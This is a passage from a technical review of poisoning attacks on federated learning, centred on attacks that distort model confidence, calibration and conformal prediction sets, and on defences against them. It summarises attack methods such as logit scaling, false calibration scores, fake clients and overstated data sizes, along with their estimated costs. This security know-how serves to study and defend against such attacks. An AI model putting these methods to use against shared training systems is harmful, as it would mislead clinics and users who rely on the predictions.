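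The attack does not easily explain the poor results for the other three methods. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, so mean confidence on the calibration examples equals accuracy and the sECE is zero, however badly the attack distorted the original values. On new examples from the same population, only sampling error remains, which is at most about 2.1 points with 500 examples at 68% accuracy. Isotonic regression and unpenalised Platt scaling also make mean confidence equal accuracy on the calibration examples if they predict whether the top answer is correct.

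If sECE was still large after calibration with 500 examples, the likely cause is the experiment itself. The calibration examples may not have represented the test set, or the researchers may have corrected each class separately and then rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1, which breaks the equality. The code would show whether either happened. With only ten examples, failure is unsurprising because the sampling error can reach 15 points, more than the average shift that either attack caused on CIFAR-10.

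Lee and colleagues also object that the server would have to recalibrate repeatedly as the global model changes. That matters if clients use the model throughout training, but if they use only the finished version, the server has to calibrate it only once per release.

### Why one temperature cannot undo the attack

Applying a single temperature after training does not reverse the attack, even though the attack works by changing the temperature during training. In the two-class equation, if malicious clients hold a quarter of the weight and train at τ = 5, an input with true probability P ends up with a logit z that is too large. Correcting it requires the T for which σ(z/T) = P, and this T differs from input to input.

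| True probability | T needed | Probability if T = 1.67 for all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.26 | 57.6% |
| 70% | 1.29 | 65.8% |
| 80% | 1.36 | 75.6% |
| 90% | 1.67 | 90.0% |
| 95% | 2.38 | 98.5% |
| 99% | 3.46 | 99.99% |

The needed T rises from 1.25 for inputs with a true probability near 50% toward 5 as that probability approaches 100%. It varies because honest clients strongly counteract the attack at moderate probabilities, but near 100% their own σ(z) is already close to 1 and can hardly rise further, so the malicious clients determine the final value of z. For an underconfidence attack with τ = 0.2, the needed T also varies, from about 0.60 at a true probability of 70% to 0.94 at 99%.

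A single temperature still helps. In the table, the attack raised a true 90% to 97.5%, an error of 7.5 points, and T = 1.67 leaves no error above 4.4 points. The corrected model is still underconfident at moderate probabilities and overconfident at the highest ones. These errors partly cancel in sECE, so the model looks better repaired than it is. The overconfidence at the top may matter most to a clinic that accepts only very confident predictions, because such a prediction is wrong once in 100 cases while the corrected model implies an error rate below one in 10,000.

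A more flexible correction, isotonic regression, could in principle remove the whole error given enough examples, because the attack preserves the order of the inputs in the two-class model. Alternatively, the server could estimate ρ and τ from labelled examples and calculate P directly from z, using P = (1 − ρ)σ(z) + ρσ(z/τ). Like Platt scaling, this method fits only two numbers, but they describe the distortion that the attack causes. Real networks don't follow the two-class model exactly, so the method would need testing before anyone relied on it.

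### Letting clients train the correction

All four standard methods need labelled examples in one place. FedCal, the method of Peng and colleagues, avoids this. In each round, after the usual training, each client fits a scaler, a small neural network that converts the model's logits into ones better calibrated for that client's data. The server then averages the scalers into a global one. Two scalers can compute the same function with their hidden neurons in a different order, so each client rearranges its neurons to match the global scaler before the averaging. FedCal also constrains the scalers to keep the ranking of the classes unchanged, which preserves accuracy.

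Peng and colleagues tested this with 20 honest clients, five per round. The table compares FedCal's ECE, in points, with that of no correction, temperature scaling with a shared validation set, and the average of temperatures that clients fit separately.

| Task and split | No correction | Shared validation set | Averaged temperatures | FedCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, α = 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
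| CIFAR-10, α = 1.0 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | 12.5 | 3.5 | 13.3 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-100, α = 1.0 | 22.5 | 4.1 | 20.3 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-100, α = 0.1 | 31.8 | 4.8 | 30.3 | 10.7 |

A single temperature fitted with representative labels removed most of a 32-point calibration error. This is encouraging for a server that faces an attacked model, although miscalibration that arises without an attack may be easier to correct with one temperature than the distortion in the two-class equation. Averaging the clients' own temperatures barely helped on CIFAR, because a temperature that suits one client's skewed data may not suit the population. FedCal did much better without a shared dataset, but its error on CIFAR-100 was still about twice that of temperature scaling with a shared dataset.

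Talpini, Civiero and colleagues use a much simpler correction in *A Federated Calibration Framework for ML-based Intrusion Detection Systems*. Their clients jointly train Platt scaling, with only two numbers per class, by federated averaging. They tested it on a classifier that sorts network traffic into normal activity and nine kinds of attack, with data divided unevenly between ten clients. This calibrated the classifier almost as well as Platt scaling trained on pooled data, and better than letting each client calibrate alone.

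Increasing the calibration data from 50 to 1,000 examples per class made little difference overall. This also suggests that a general need for more data doesn't explain Lee and colleagues' weak results for Platt scaling. Under every method, ECE was still much higher for attacks with few examples in the dataset, such as ransomware. An average over all traffic would largely hide this, although an operator might care most about predictions for those attacks.

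Talpini and colleagues also describe a method by other researchers that adds a penalty for miscalibration to each client's training loss. A malicious client controls its own training code, so it could leave the penalty out. FedCal and federated Platt scaling work after local training, so they can correct errors that malicious updates have already caused, but they too let every client contribute to the correction. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Talpini and colleagues included malicious clients in their experiments.

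## What happens when clients poison shared predictions or the calibration step

Many ways of monitoring and repairing confidence depend on numbers that clients report, so one dishonest client can also hide a large error by lying about its results. Suppose ten hospitals with 200 labelled cases each test a ten-class model that is 67.6% accurate and has a mean confidence of 81.1%, like the CIFAR-10 model that Lee and colleagues attacked at τ = 5. Nine hospitals report honestly. The tenth claims that all its predictions were correct, each with 10% confidence, the lowest possible with ten classes. The totals then give an accuracy of 70.9% and a mean confidence of 74.0%, so the model seems overconfident by about 3 points instead of 13.5. The tenth hospital could hide the rest by claiming to have tested more cases. Under secure aggregation, the server sees only the totals, so it can't detect that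 the tenth hospital's report is absurd.

### Poisoned predictions in federated distillation

In federated distillation, clients exchange predictions during training, usually instead of model parameters. Each client trains on its private data, runs its model on a public dataset and uploads the resulting logits. The server averages the logits, and each client then trains its model to reproduce the averages. Clients can therefore use different kinds of networks, and they usually send much less data than they would if they shared parameters.

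Yu, Zhu and Hu (2024), in *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures*, designed an attack on these uploads. The attacker first trains a model on the public data to learn which classes it rates as similar. It then rearranges the logits to destroy this pattern, gives the highest score to the least likely class, and multiplies the scores to increase their influence on the average. Yu and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with 10% to 30% of the clients malicious. At 30%, accuracy fell in all three distillation systems. FedDF, in which the server converts the logits to probabilities and does the distillation itself, was the most resistant.

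*Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a later attack that makes the wrong answers more plausible. A malicious client gives a high score S to the class that its model ranks second, and −S to every other class, including the one ranked first. For example, it might confidently label a picture of a cat as "deer". In tests on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients and non-IID data, average accuracy in a basic distillation system fell from 56.1% to 52.6% when 10% of clients were malicious, and to 39.7% when 30% were. In another system, FedCache, it fell from 53.0% to 39.3% and 26.9%, respectively. Tang and colleagues did not test any defences.

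Both attacks target accuracy, so anyone who tests accuracy would notice them, and neither paper measured calibration. But one of Tang and colleagues' baselines, in which malicious clients sent only zeros, may have been an unintended attack on confidence. With 30% malicious clients, accuracy in the basic system was 56.5%, about the same as without an attack. If the server averages raw logits, however, the zeros shrink every average by about 30% without changing which class ranks highest. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1.4, 0.7 and 0, and confidence falls from 0.67 to 0.57.

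An attacker could raise confidence just as easily without changing its training, by multiplying its honest logits by a constant. If a quarter of the clients multiply theirs by 5, the averaged logits double, which has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5.

The countermeasure that Yu and colleagues tested would probably miss an attack that only scales the logits. The server averages each client's logits for every class, groups similar clients together, and assumes that the largest group is honest. It then weights each client by the cosine similarity between its logits and the centre of that group. When 30% of clients were malicious, this method brought accuracy close to its level without an attack. But cosine similarity ignores scale, so a client that multiplied honest logits by 5 would get the same weight as an honest client.

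The server sees every client's predictions on the same public examples, so it could compare the clients' confidence directly. This carries the same risk of false alarms as testing submitted models. The server could also rescale all uploads to a common size before averaging them.

### Prediction sets and false scores

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty as a set of possible answers instead of a single probability. The user chooses a coverage, such as 90%, and the method builds sets that contain the correct answer at least that often on average. It requires a calibration set of held-out labelled examples. The coverage guarantee holds for any model, however badly calibrated, as long as the calibration examples and new inputs are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, as with random draws from the same population.

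A common method gives each calibration example a nonconformity score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true class. A high score means that the model fitted the example badly. With n examples and a desired coverage of 1 − α, the threshold is the score in position

⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new input, the set contains every class whose score is no higher than the threshold.

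Suppose the desired coverage is 80% and the clients together hold nine examples, with scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. The threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.70, so the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.30. Now suppose a malicious client holds the examples scoring 0.10, 0.30 and 0.70 and reports false scores for them. The table shows the effect on a new input for which the model gives classes A to D probabilities of 0.55, 0.32, 0.08 and 0.05.

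| Malicious client reports | Threshold | Lowest probability included | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 0.70 | 0.30 | A, B |
| Three zeros | 0.55 | 0.45 | A |
| Three ones | 1.00 | 0 | A, B, C, D |

False low scores make the prediction sets too small, so they miss the correct answer too often, while false high scores make the sets too large to be useful.

The size of both effects follows from the attackers' share of the calibration examples, ρ. If attackers report only zeros, a fraction 1 − α of all scores still lies below the threshold, but ρ of these are fake. The coverage on honest data is therefore

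(1 − α − ρ) / (1 − ρ)

For a desired coverage of 90%, false low scores reduce coverage to 88.9% with 10% attackers and 83.3% with 40%. False high scores are far more damaging. Once the attackers' share of the calibration examples (ρ) exceeds the allowed error rate (α), the threshold rises to the maximum and every set contains every class. Attackers need just over 10% of the examples to do this at 90% coverage, and just over 1% at 99% coverage. However, users would notice immediately if every set contained every class, whereas a small loss of coverage becomes visible only when someone compares the sets with true labels.

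### Filtering the clients' reports

Kang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction*, proposed a defence called Rob-FCP. "Byzantine" is the technical term for participants that may behave in any way at all, including maliciously. The defence has four steps:

1. Each client sorts its scores into H bins and sends the server the fraction in each bin. This list of fractions is its histogram vector.
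2. The server computes the distance between every pair of vectors.
3. It gives each client a maliciousness score, the average distance to its nearest neighbours. The number of neighbours is one less than the number of honest clients.
4. It keeps as many clients as it believes to be honest, choosing those with the lowest maliciousness scores, and computes the threshold from their vectors alone.

This resembles Multi-Krum's treatment of model updates, but histograms have far fewer dimensions and vary less between honest clients.

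Kang and colleagues tested the defence on five datasets with up to 40% malicious clients. The table shows coverage in percent, followed by average set size, for three of these datasets with 40% malicious clients. The target coverage was 90%.

| False reports | Defence | CIFAR-10 | Sleep recordings | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 89.8, 2.31 | 89.7, 1.35 | 90.1, 1.36 |
| Scores that shrink the sets | None | 82.9, 1.76 | 83.5, 1.10 | 83.7, 1.06 |
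| | Rob-FCP | 89.7, 2.32 | 90.1, 1.37 | 90.0, 1.36 |
| Scores that enlarge the sets | None | 100, 10.00 | 100, 6.00 | 100, 9.00 |
| | Rob-FCP | 89.2, 2.35 | 90.1, 1.37 | 90.0, 1.34 |
| Scores with random noise | None | 97.0, 3.86 | 93.7, 1.61 | 100, 6.94 |
| | Rob-FCP | 92.1, 2.62 | 90.0, 1.36 | 92.6, 1.59 |

Without the defence, coverage under the set-shrinking attack was close to the 83.3% that the formula predicts. The formula also fits the sleep recordings at smaller shares of malicious clients, where measured coverage was 88.9% at 10% and about 87.5% at 20%. Even 10% malicious clients could make the sets almost useless. On CIFAR-10 with non-IID data, the enlarging attack raised the average set size from 2.3 to 8.8 out of ten classes. Rob-FCP removed nearly all of the damage from both attacks.

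An attacker could avoid the filter by imitating honest reports. But when Kang and colleagues had malicious clients copy an honest client's histogram, coverage stayed between 88% and 92% even without the defence. An attacker therefore has to give up most of its influence to stay hidden.

The server also needs a good estimate of how many clients are malicious. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, coverage was 90.8% when the server assumed that 25% were malicious, apparently the true share. Coverage fell to 86.8% when the server assumed 5% and so kept malicious clients, and to 88.0% when it assumed 45% and so discarded honest ones. Kang and colleagues also estimated the number from the histograms, and coverage with this estimate was almost as good as with the true number.

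The filter has to inspect each client's histogram, so the server can't use ordinary secure aggregation for this step. In principle, the same filter could protect the simpler calibration totals. The hospital that claimed 100% accuracy at 10% confidence would stand out if the server saw its report separately.

### The coverage bound

Kang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on coverage. It requires fewer malicious clients than honest ones, and a server that knows how many examples each client holds. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, coverage is at least 1 − α minus three penalties. The largest is often

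P = (H · q / (2√n)) · (1 + (N / n) · 2 / (1 − τ))

In this formula, n is the number of calibration examples held by the smallest honest client, N is the total number held by all malicious clients, and τ is the ratio of malicious to honest clients, not a temperature. The factor q comes from the normal distribution and grows slowly with the number of bins and the number of honest clients.

For ten hospitals, one of them malicious, with 200 examples each and ten bins, q is about 3.45 and P is about 4. Coverage must lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative. Each hospital would need about 1.3 million examples to bring P down to 0.05. Kang and colleagues report bounds close to the measured coverage on Tiny-ImageNet, but for small institutions the evidence for Rob-FCP comes from its experiments rather than the theorem.

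Differences between honest clients cause another penalty, Nσ / (n(1 − τ)), where σ is the largest difference between two honest clients' expected histograms. More data reduces this penalty only if honest clients gain examples faster than malicious ones. For example, if all ten hospitals double their data, the penalty stays the same because N/n doesn't change. The remaining penalty comes from compressing the scores into bins.

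### Poisoned training and calibration data

Rob-FCP protects only the calibration step. In *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, Scholten and Günnemann (2024) consider an attacker who can add, delete or alter a limited number of examples in both the training and the calibration data. They want to guarantee that the attacker can't add classes to an individual prediction set or remove classes from it.

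To limit the effect of poisoned training data, Scholten and Günnemann divide the training examples into separate groups and train one classifier on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to a group based on its content, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, so adding or deleting one example can affect only one classifier. The score of a class depends on the share of classifiers that vote for it. They pass these shares through a softmax because the raw shares made the prediction sets too large.

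They also split the calibration data into groups, and each group produces its own threshold and prediction set. The final set contains only the classes that appear in enough of these sets. With 22 groups and a desired coverage of 90%, a class must appear in at least 18. Each poisoned calibration example can change at most one set, so if all 22 sets include a class, four poisoned examples can't remove it from the final set, but five might.

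The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 calibration images. The last column shows the share of test images for which no permitted attack could remove a class from the prediction set.

| Data at risk | Groups | Coverage | Average set size | Poisoned examples | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 22 | 90.2% | 0.94 | 4 | Over 93% |
| Training | 100 | 90.7% | 3.18 | 4 | Over 34% |
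| Both | 100 training, 40 calibration | 92% | 3.41 | 3 of each | Over 31% |

Protecting the calibration data keeps the prediction sets small, with an average size below 1 because some sets are empty. Protecting the training data raises the average to more than three classes, because each of the 100 classifiers is trained on only about 500 images and is less accurate. Even then, most sets have no guarantee against four poisoned images out of 50,000. With g calibration groups of equal size, the method also needs at least g(1/α − 1) calibration examples for coverage of 1 − α. For 40 groups, that is 360 examples at 90% coverage and 3,960 at 99%.

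These guarantees don't carry over directly to federated learning. They hold only for a limited number of poisoned examples, while a malicious client may hold thousands and can send any update. The groups would have to consist of whole clients. Ten hospitals could form five pairs that each train their own model, so one malicious hospital could corrupt only one of the five models. But each model would learn from only a fifth of the data, which would lose much of the benefit of training together.

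Voting on the calibration side is easier to adapt. Each of the ten hospitals could compute its own threshold for the shared model. Under the same voting rule, the final set would include a class if at least eight of the ten thresholds allowed it. Two dishonest hospitals couldn't remove a class that all ten would include if they were honest, but three could. The coverage guarantee would still require the hospitals' calibration cases and new patients to be exchangeable, and non-IID data violate that assumption.

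### Coverage when the model's confidence is poisoned

Scholten and Günnemann point out that poisoned training alone can't break average coverage as long as calibration examples and new inputs remain exchangeable. The calibration step measures the errors of the model it receives, even a poisoned one, and sets the threshold to match. An attacker could still break coverage by learning which examples the calibration set contains and training the model to behave differently on them.

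A poisoned model may still produce less informative sets. *Partial Model Sharing Improves Byzantine Resilience in Federated Conformal Prediction* shows this in simulations with numerical predictions, where the prediction set is an interval. Of 100 clients, 20 added random noise to their updates and later reported false scores. Rob-FCP kept coverage at about 90%, but its intervals were 1.8 times as wide as those of a method that also protected training.

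That method, partial sharing, has clients exchange only a random part of the model in each round, 15 of 50 parameters in these simulations. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (Lari, Arablouei and Werner, 2026) gives a fuller analysis, showing that as clients share less of the model, the expected energy of each attacker's noise shrinks in proportion. It also explains that poisoned training makes false calibration reports harder to detect because a worse model makes honest clients' scores more varied, so their histograms differ more and the malicious ones stand out less.

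The theory covers linear models and random noise, but a temperature attacker pushes the model steadily in one direction. Partial sharing would weaken honest and malicious updates by the same proportion, so in the two-class model the balance between honest and malicious clients and the shift in confidence would stay the same.

Conformal prediction could be a better defense against the temperature attack. In the two-class model, the attack preserves the order of the probabilities, so the scores of calibration examples and new inputs change in the same way, and the threshold moves with them. The same classes pass the threshold, so the prediction sets stay the same. With more classes, a class's poisoned probability also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the others, so the order can change between inputs and the sets may grow. None of these papers tested conformal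 prediction against the temperature attack.

This would help a clinic that reviews every patient whose set contains more than one diagnosis. It wouldn't protect a clinic that reviews patients whose predictions fall below a fixed confidence, because conformal prediction doesn't correct the probabilities. Coverage is also only an average. If the sets always missed the correct diagnosis for 2% of patients, overall coverage could still be 90%, with about 92% for everyone else.

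Reliable coverage depends on honest calibration data, but a hospital doesn't have to trust other clients to supply it. With 200 labelled cases of its own, it can calibrate the shared model itself, which removes the threat of false reports and fits the threshold to its own patients. Sampling error will make the hospital's actual coverage vary, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. A phone with a handful of labelled examples has too little data to calibrate the model this way.

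## Whether enough clients can be gathered and coordinated

The temperature attack, false predictions and false calibration scores all need malicious clients. Lee and colleagues gave their attacker 13 clients out of 50. Sceptics accept that such a group could shift a model's confidence, but doubt that anyone could control a similar share of a system with millions of phones.

### How many phones an attacker could control

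*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) makes this case in most detail. It points out that research on poisoning usually assumes that 20% to 50% of clients are malicious. Gboard, the keyboard from Google, where two of the paper's four authors worked, has about a billion installations, so a quarter of its clients would be 250 million devices.

Their own limits are far lower. They allow 0.1% of clients for data poisoning, where the attacker can change only the training data on a device, and 0.01% for model poisoning, where the attacker breaks into the device and changes the update. The temperature attack changes the training code, so the 0.01% limit applies to it. Both limits are informed judgements based on surveys and discussions among specialists, not on counts of compromised phones.

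An attacker could gather clients by buying phones for about $25 each and breaking into their operating systems, paying for access to a botnet (a network of infected devices), or building one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade antimalware services and Android's checks for tampering, and perhaps pay engineers to keep the malicious training code working as the app changes. Buying 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, and buying 25% would cost more than $6 billion.

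Shejwalkar and colleagues add that people with this much access could make money from bank fraud or ransomware, or could directly change how the app behaves. The last option is a serious objection to an attack on confidence, because malware that controls a phone can already make an app on it display any confidence. Poisoning the shared model only extends the attack to phones the attacker doesn't control. If the attacker controls a quarter of the phones, that adds three for every one it controls.

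Shejwalkar and colleagues also simulated attacks at these low shares, with 1,000 to 34,000 clients in total and 25 to 50 in each round. All the attacks were designed to lower accuracy. The table gives accuracy in percent under plain averaging.

| Task | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |
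| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |

The FEMNIST row is uncertain because the same paper elsewhere reports losses of about five points for data poisoning and two for model poisoning.

Plain averaging also looks safer here than it would be in use, because Shejwalkar and colleagues recorded the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. A model that reached 83% and then collapsed would still count as 83%. This is a fair measure for an operator who tests every round and keeps the best model, but choosing the round by accuracy wouldn't protect against a shift in confidence, which barely affects accuracy.

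The evidence is stronger for servers that use norm bounding, a defence that needs little computation and shortens any update longer than a fixed limit. With norm bounding, the attacks reduced accuracy by less than one point on all three datasets, even when 1% of clients were malicious. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, accuracy fell by less than five points.

### What a small share could do to confidence

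None of these tests measured confidence, but the two-class equation gives a rough estimate of how much such small shares could shift it. The values below are calculated from that simplified model with τ = 5 and have not been tested experimentally.

| Attacker share (ρ) | Error at a true 70%, in points | Error at a true 90%, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.9 | 7.5 |
| 20% | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 3.0 |
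| 1% | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 0.1% | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| 0.01% | 0.0016 | 0.0029 |

If the attacker controls 0.1% of the weight, a confidence that should be 70% becomes 70.016%. The server would need more than eight million labelled examples to bring the standard error of its signed calibration error (sECE) down to the size of that shift, and an app with a fixed threshold would behave almost exactly as before. The shift measured on CIFAR-10 was larger than the model predicts, but even ten times the predicted shift would be less than a third of a percentage point. To move a confidence that should be 90% by one point, the attacker would need about 3.4% of the weight, or 34 million phones out of a billion.

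An attacker could try to give each of its clients more weight, for instance by overstating how much data they hold. If 0.1% of clients each claim 100 times the average amount of data, they get 9.1% of the weight, and the error at a true probability of 70% rises from 0.016 to about 1.5 percentage points. Multiplying their updates by 100 would have the same effect in the two-class model.

Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend limiting the size of each client's dataset, which they found highly effective. They tested the limit only against data poisoning, where attackers trained on large amounts of mislabelled data. It should also restrict false claims about data size, since no client can gain more weight than the limit allows. Secure aggregation would hide the individual claims from the server. The server could avoid this problem by giving every client the same weight, but the model would lose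 some accuracy if honest clients hold very different amounts of data.

Larger updates are riskier for the attacker. If the server can measure each update, norm bounding removes most of the advantage. If it can't, the attacker still has a problem, because most of a temperature attacker's update is ordinary training on one client's data. Multiplying the update by 100 would pull the model strongly towards that data and probably reduce accuracy, so the attack would no longer be silent.

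*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 software platforms for federated learning. Only three offer an aggregation rule designed to resist poisoning, so many servers may not use such defences. But only four of the nine industrial platforms support secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server, so many servers could probably at least measure the length of each update.

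### Random selection of clients

Chen and colleagues argue that many experiments also give attackers too much control over when they take part. Some assume a fixed number of malicious clients in every round, although a real server picks clients at random. If the server picks ten of 100 clients per round, an attacker would have to control about 70 of the 100 to get at least four malicious clients picked in 99% of rounds. A given client has a one in 100,000 chance of being picked five times in a row.

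Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks on six datasets of images, text and tables. Between 1% and 10% of the 100 clients were malicious, and the server picked ten clients at random each round. The researchers compared an idealised setting with one in which clients held uneven data, slower devices trained for less time and some uploads failed. They measured each attack's average success over the last tenth of the rounds, how much that success varied, and whether ordinary accuracy suffered.

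Most of the attacks worked almost perfectly in the idealised setting, but their success in the more realistic one depended heavily on the task. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, one attack remained effective while three others mostly failed. On Purchase100, an attack called DBA did well at one proportion of malicious clients, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same proportion. Several attacks still succeeded on CIFAR-10 and on both text datasets. Adding malicious clients didn't always make an attack more successful.

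This evidence concerns backdoors, which must teach the model an unusual response that honest clients' training tends to remove. The temperature attack depends less on timing. Its clients don't have to be picked together, because each one pushes confidence the same way whenever the server picks it. Lee and colleagues picked clients at random, so their results already include the effect of malicious clients being picked at different times.

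In their main experiment, 13 of the 50 clients were malicious and the server picked five per round. The probability of a round without any attacker is the number of ways to pick five of the 37 honest clients, divided by the number of ways to pick five of all 50:

C(37, 5) / C(50, 5) = 435,897 / 2,118,760 ≈ 0.206

The other cases follow in the same way.

| Malicious clients among the five | Share of rounds |
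|---|---|
| 0 | 20.6% |
| 1 | 40.5% |
| 2 | 28.6% |
| 3 or more | 10.3% |

The attackers' share of a round varies much less when rounds are larger. If 26% of all clients were malicious and a server picked 1,000 clients, the share in a round would usually be within three points of 26%. If 0.01% were malicious, the rate Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, a malicious client would appear in about one round in ten and have a thousandth of the weight in that round.

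### Whether the shift fades between attacks

An attacker has to take part often if rounds with only honest clients quickly undo the shift in calibration. Otherwise, occasional participation may be enough, and the damage may last after the attack ends.

In the two-class model the shift does fade, but at very different speeds. Suppose that all clients become honest. Each training step then moves the logit z by η(P − σ(z)), where η is the learning rate and P the true probability. Near the correct value, a step multiplies the remaining error in z by about

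1 − η · P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) is 0.21 at a true probability of 70% and 0.0099 at 99%, so the error fades about 21 times more slowly at 99%. Overconfidence would therefore last longest for the most confident predictions, which people are least likely to check. A real network may recover faster, because one change to its shared parameters can correct many inputs at once.

Lee and colleagues never removed their attackers, so they didn't measure this recovery. Their results with 10% malicious clients suggest that it takes more than a round or two, because confidence was still visibly shifted at the end even though runs of clean rounds average between two and three rounds at that share. These results are not much help in predicting recovery on phones, where a clean run might last ten rounds and each attacked round would do far less harm.

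Chen and colleagues note that recent backdoor studies measure durability, an attack's success rate after the attackers stop sending poisoned updates. An attack on confidence could be tested the same way, by stopping it halfway through training and measuring the sECE in every later round.

The attack could also have a lasting effect if the operator releases a model while its confidence is distorted. As Shejwalkar and colleagues explain, the model a phone uses for predictions is separate from the one it is helping to train. Users would therefore keep the distorted model until the next release, however quickly training recovers. But an attacker who doesn't choose the rounds or know the release date can't easily time the attack to a release.

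### The price of fake and compromised clients

Besides buying or infecting real phones, an attacker can also invent clients, for example by running many simulated Android phones on one computer. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compares the two methods, along with a hybrid in which the attacker compromises a few real clients and uses their data to make its fake ones more convincing.

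In the hybrid method, the attacker trains an image generator on the compromised clients' data and gives the synthetic images to the fake clients. The attacker then uses these images to work out poisoned updates that the server's defence is unlikely to stop. Purely fake clients have no data and just push the global model towards a random, useless one.

The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, with 25 taking part in each round. The table gives the model's highest accuracy under norm bounding when 10% of all clients were malicious.

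| Malicious clients | Estimated cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 112 fake | $112 | 52.5% |
| 1 compromised, 110 fake | $111 | 49.5% |
| 3 compromised, 108 fake | $300 | 46.2% |
| 5 compromised, 106 fake | $500 | 44.8% |
| 100 compromised | $10,000 | 41.7% |

With five compromised clients, the hybrid attack did nearly as much damage as the attack that used only compromised clients, at a twentieth of the cost. Mozaffari and colleagues base these costs on the assumptions that access to an infected device costs $1 and that only 1% of infected devices have the target app, so the attacker must buy access to 100 devices to get one real client. Different assumptions would affect the dollar amounts more than the ranking of the attacks. The cost also grows with the size of the system. Even at $1 each, fake clients making up 10% of a system with a billion real phones would cost about $111 million.

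The temperature attack is harder to mount with fake clients because it needs correctly labelled data to keep accuracy high. Synthetic images might be enough, but probably not if they are based on a single compromised client's data. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the one compromised client held a single picture of an aeroplane and no examples of three other classes. Fake clients trained on such data would probably reduce accuracy for the missing classes, which an operator might notice.

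A cruder method would need no data. A fake client could return the global model with every number in its last layer multiplied by the same constant, which scales all the logits and preserves the ranking of the classes. Lee and colleagues didn't test this. A server that can see individual updates could easily recognise such a client, because only the last layer would have changed.

### Agreeing on a direction without exchanging messages

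An attacker with enough clients still has to coordinate them. Some attacks require malicious clients to exchange information in every round to estimate what honest updates look like and send nearly identical poisoned ones. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) argues that this is impractical with many devices because firewalls may detect the traffic, phones join and leave unpredictably, and the attack can fail if the server directing it is shut down.

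XFED, introduced in April 2026, needs no messages between malicious clients. Each one computes an honest update, then adds a push in roughly the opposite direction. It bases the size of the push on how much the global model changed between earlier rounds, so that its update won't stand out. The malicious clients share the same goal because they run the same code. Mouri and colleagues tested XFED on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 20% of them malicious. The stronger version of the attack lowered accuracy by 76.5 percentage points under plain averaging, 21.9 under Multi-Krum and 8.8 under FLTrust.

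XFED shows that compromised clients can attack without exchanging messages, but an attacker still has to control those clients. Mouri and colleagues suggest that malware could infect enough phones, and mention Triada, existing malware that takes control of Android devices. They don't show that such malware could reach 20% of the clients in a large system. Most of their tests also model groups of institutions, and they consider it extremely difficult to breach several members of such a group.

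*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, September 2026) describes Fed-ADR, an attack in which a central coordinator collects the malicious clients' updates in each round. The coordinator knows which defence the server uses, so it can simulate the defence and adjust the updates until they pass. On MNIST, the attack reduced accuracy from 92.6% to 9.2% despite a defence that examines each client's past behaviour.

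Both attacks aim to destroy accuracy. Doing so is more conspicuous than shifting confidence and depends more on evading the server's filters. The temperature attack needs much less coordination than Fed-ADR. Its clients only need the same temperature and the matching learning rate, and the attacker can write both into the malicious code before training starts. A client doesn't need to know what other clients are doing or whether there are any others.

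The malicious clients have to agree on a direction, because opposite settings partly cancel. Suppose attackers hold a quarter of the weight, and half of them use τ = 5 while the other half use τ = 0.2. In the two-class model, a true probability of 70% becomes 68.1%, compared with 74.9% if all of them use τ = 5 and 62.4% if all use τ = 0.2. A true probability of 90% becomes 92.9%, compared with 97.5% if all use τ = 5. Clients could end up with opposite settings if two unrelated attackers targeted the same system, or if each client chose its direction by testing the global model on its own unusual data.

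A shared setting may also make attackers easier to find. FoolsGold, for example, gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another. Suppose the updates of two honest clients typically have a cosine similarity of 0.30. Suppose also that each malicious update has a similarity of 0.93 to the honest update the same client would have sent, the lowest value Lee and colleagues measured. If the attack added exactly the same change to every malicious update, at right angles to the honest ones, two attackers would have a similarity of about 0.39. This is clearly higher than 0.30, but with non-IID data many honest pairs could be equally similar. Attackers could also make their updates less alike by using slightly different temperatures. Fake clients that trained on copies of the same data would be much easier to spot.

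Shaaban and colleagues propose defending against their own attack by comparing each client's update with its earlier ones. A temperature attacker might pass this test, because a client that trains at τ = 5 from the beginning behaves consistently. A phone that takes part only once has no history to compare. Their system also repairs the model by estimating what the malicious clients' updates would have been without the attack and rebuilding from those estimates. On MNIST, this restored accuracy to about 90% with less than a twentieth of the computation of retraining. If the attack damaged only confidence, recalibrating the finished model would be simpler.

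### Checking devices and clients

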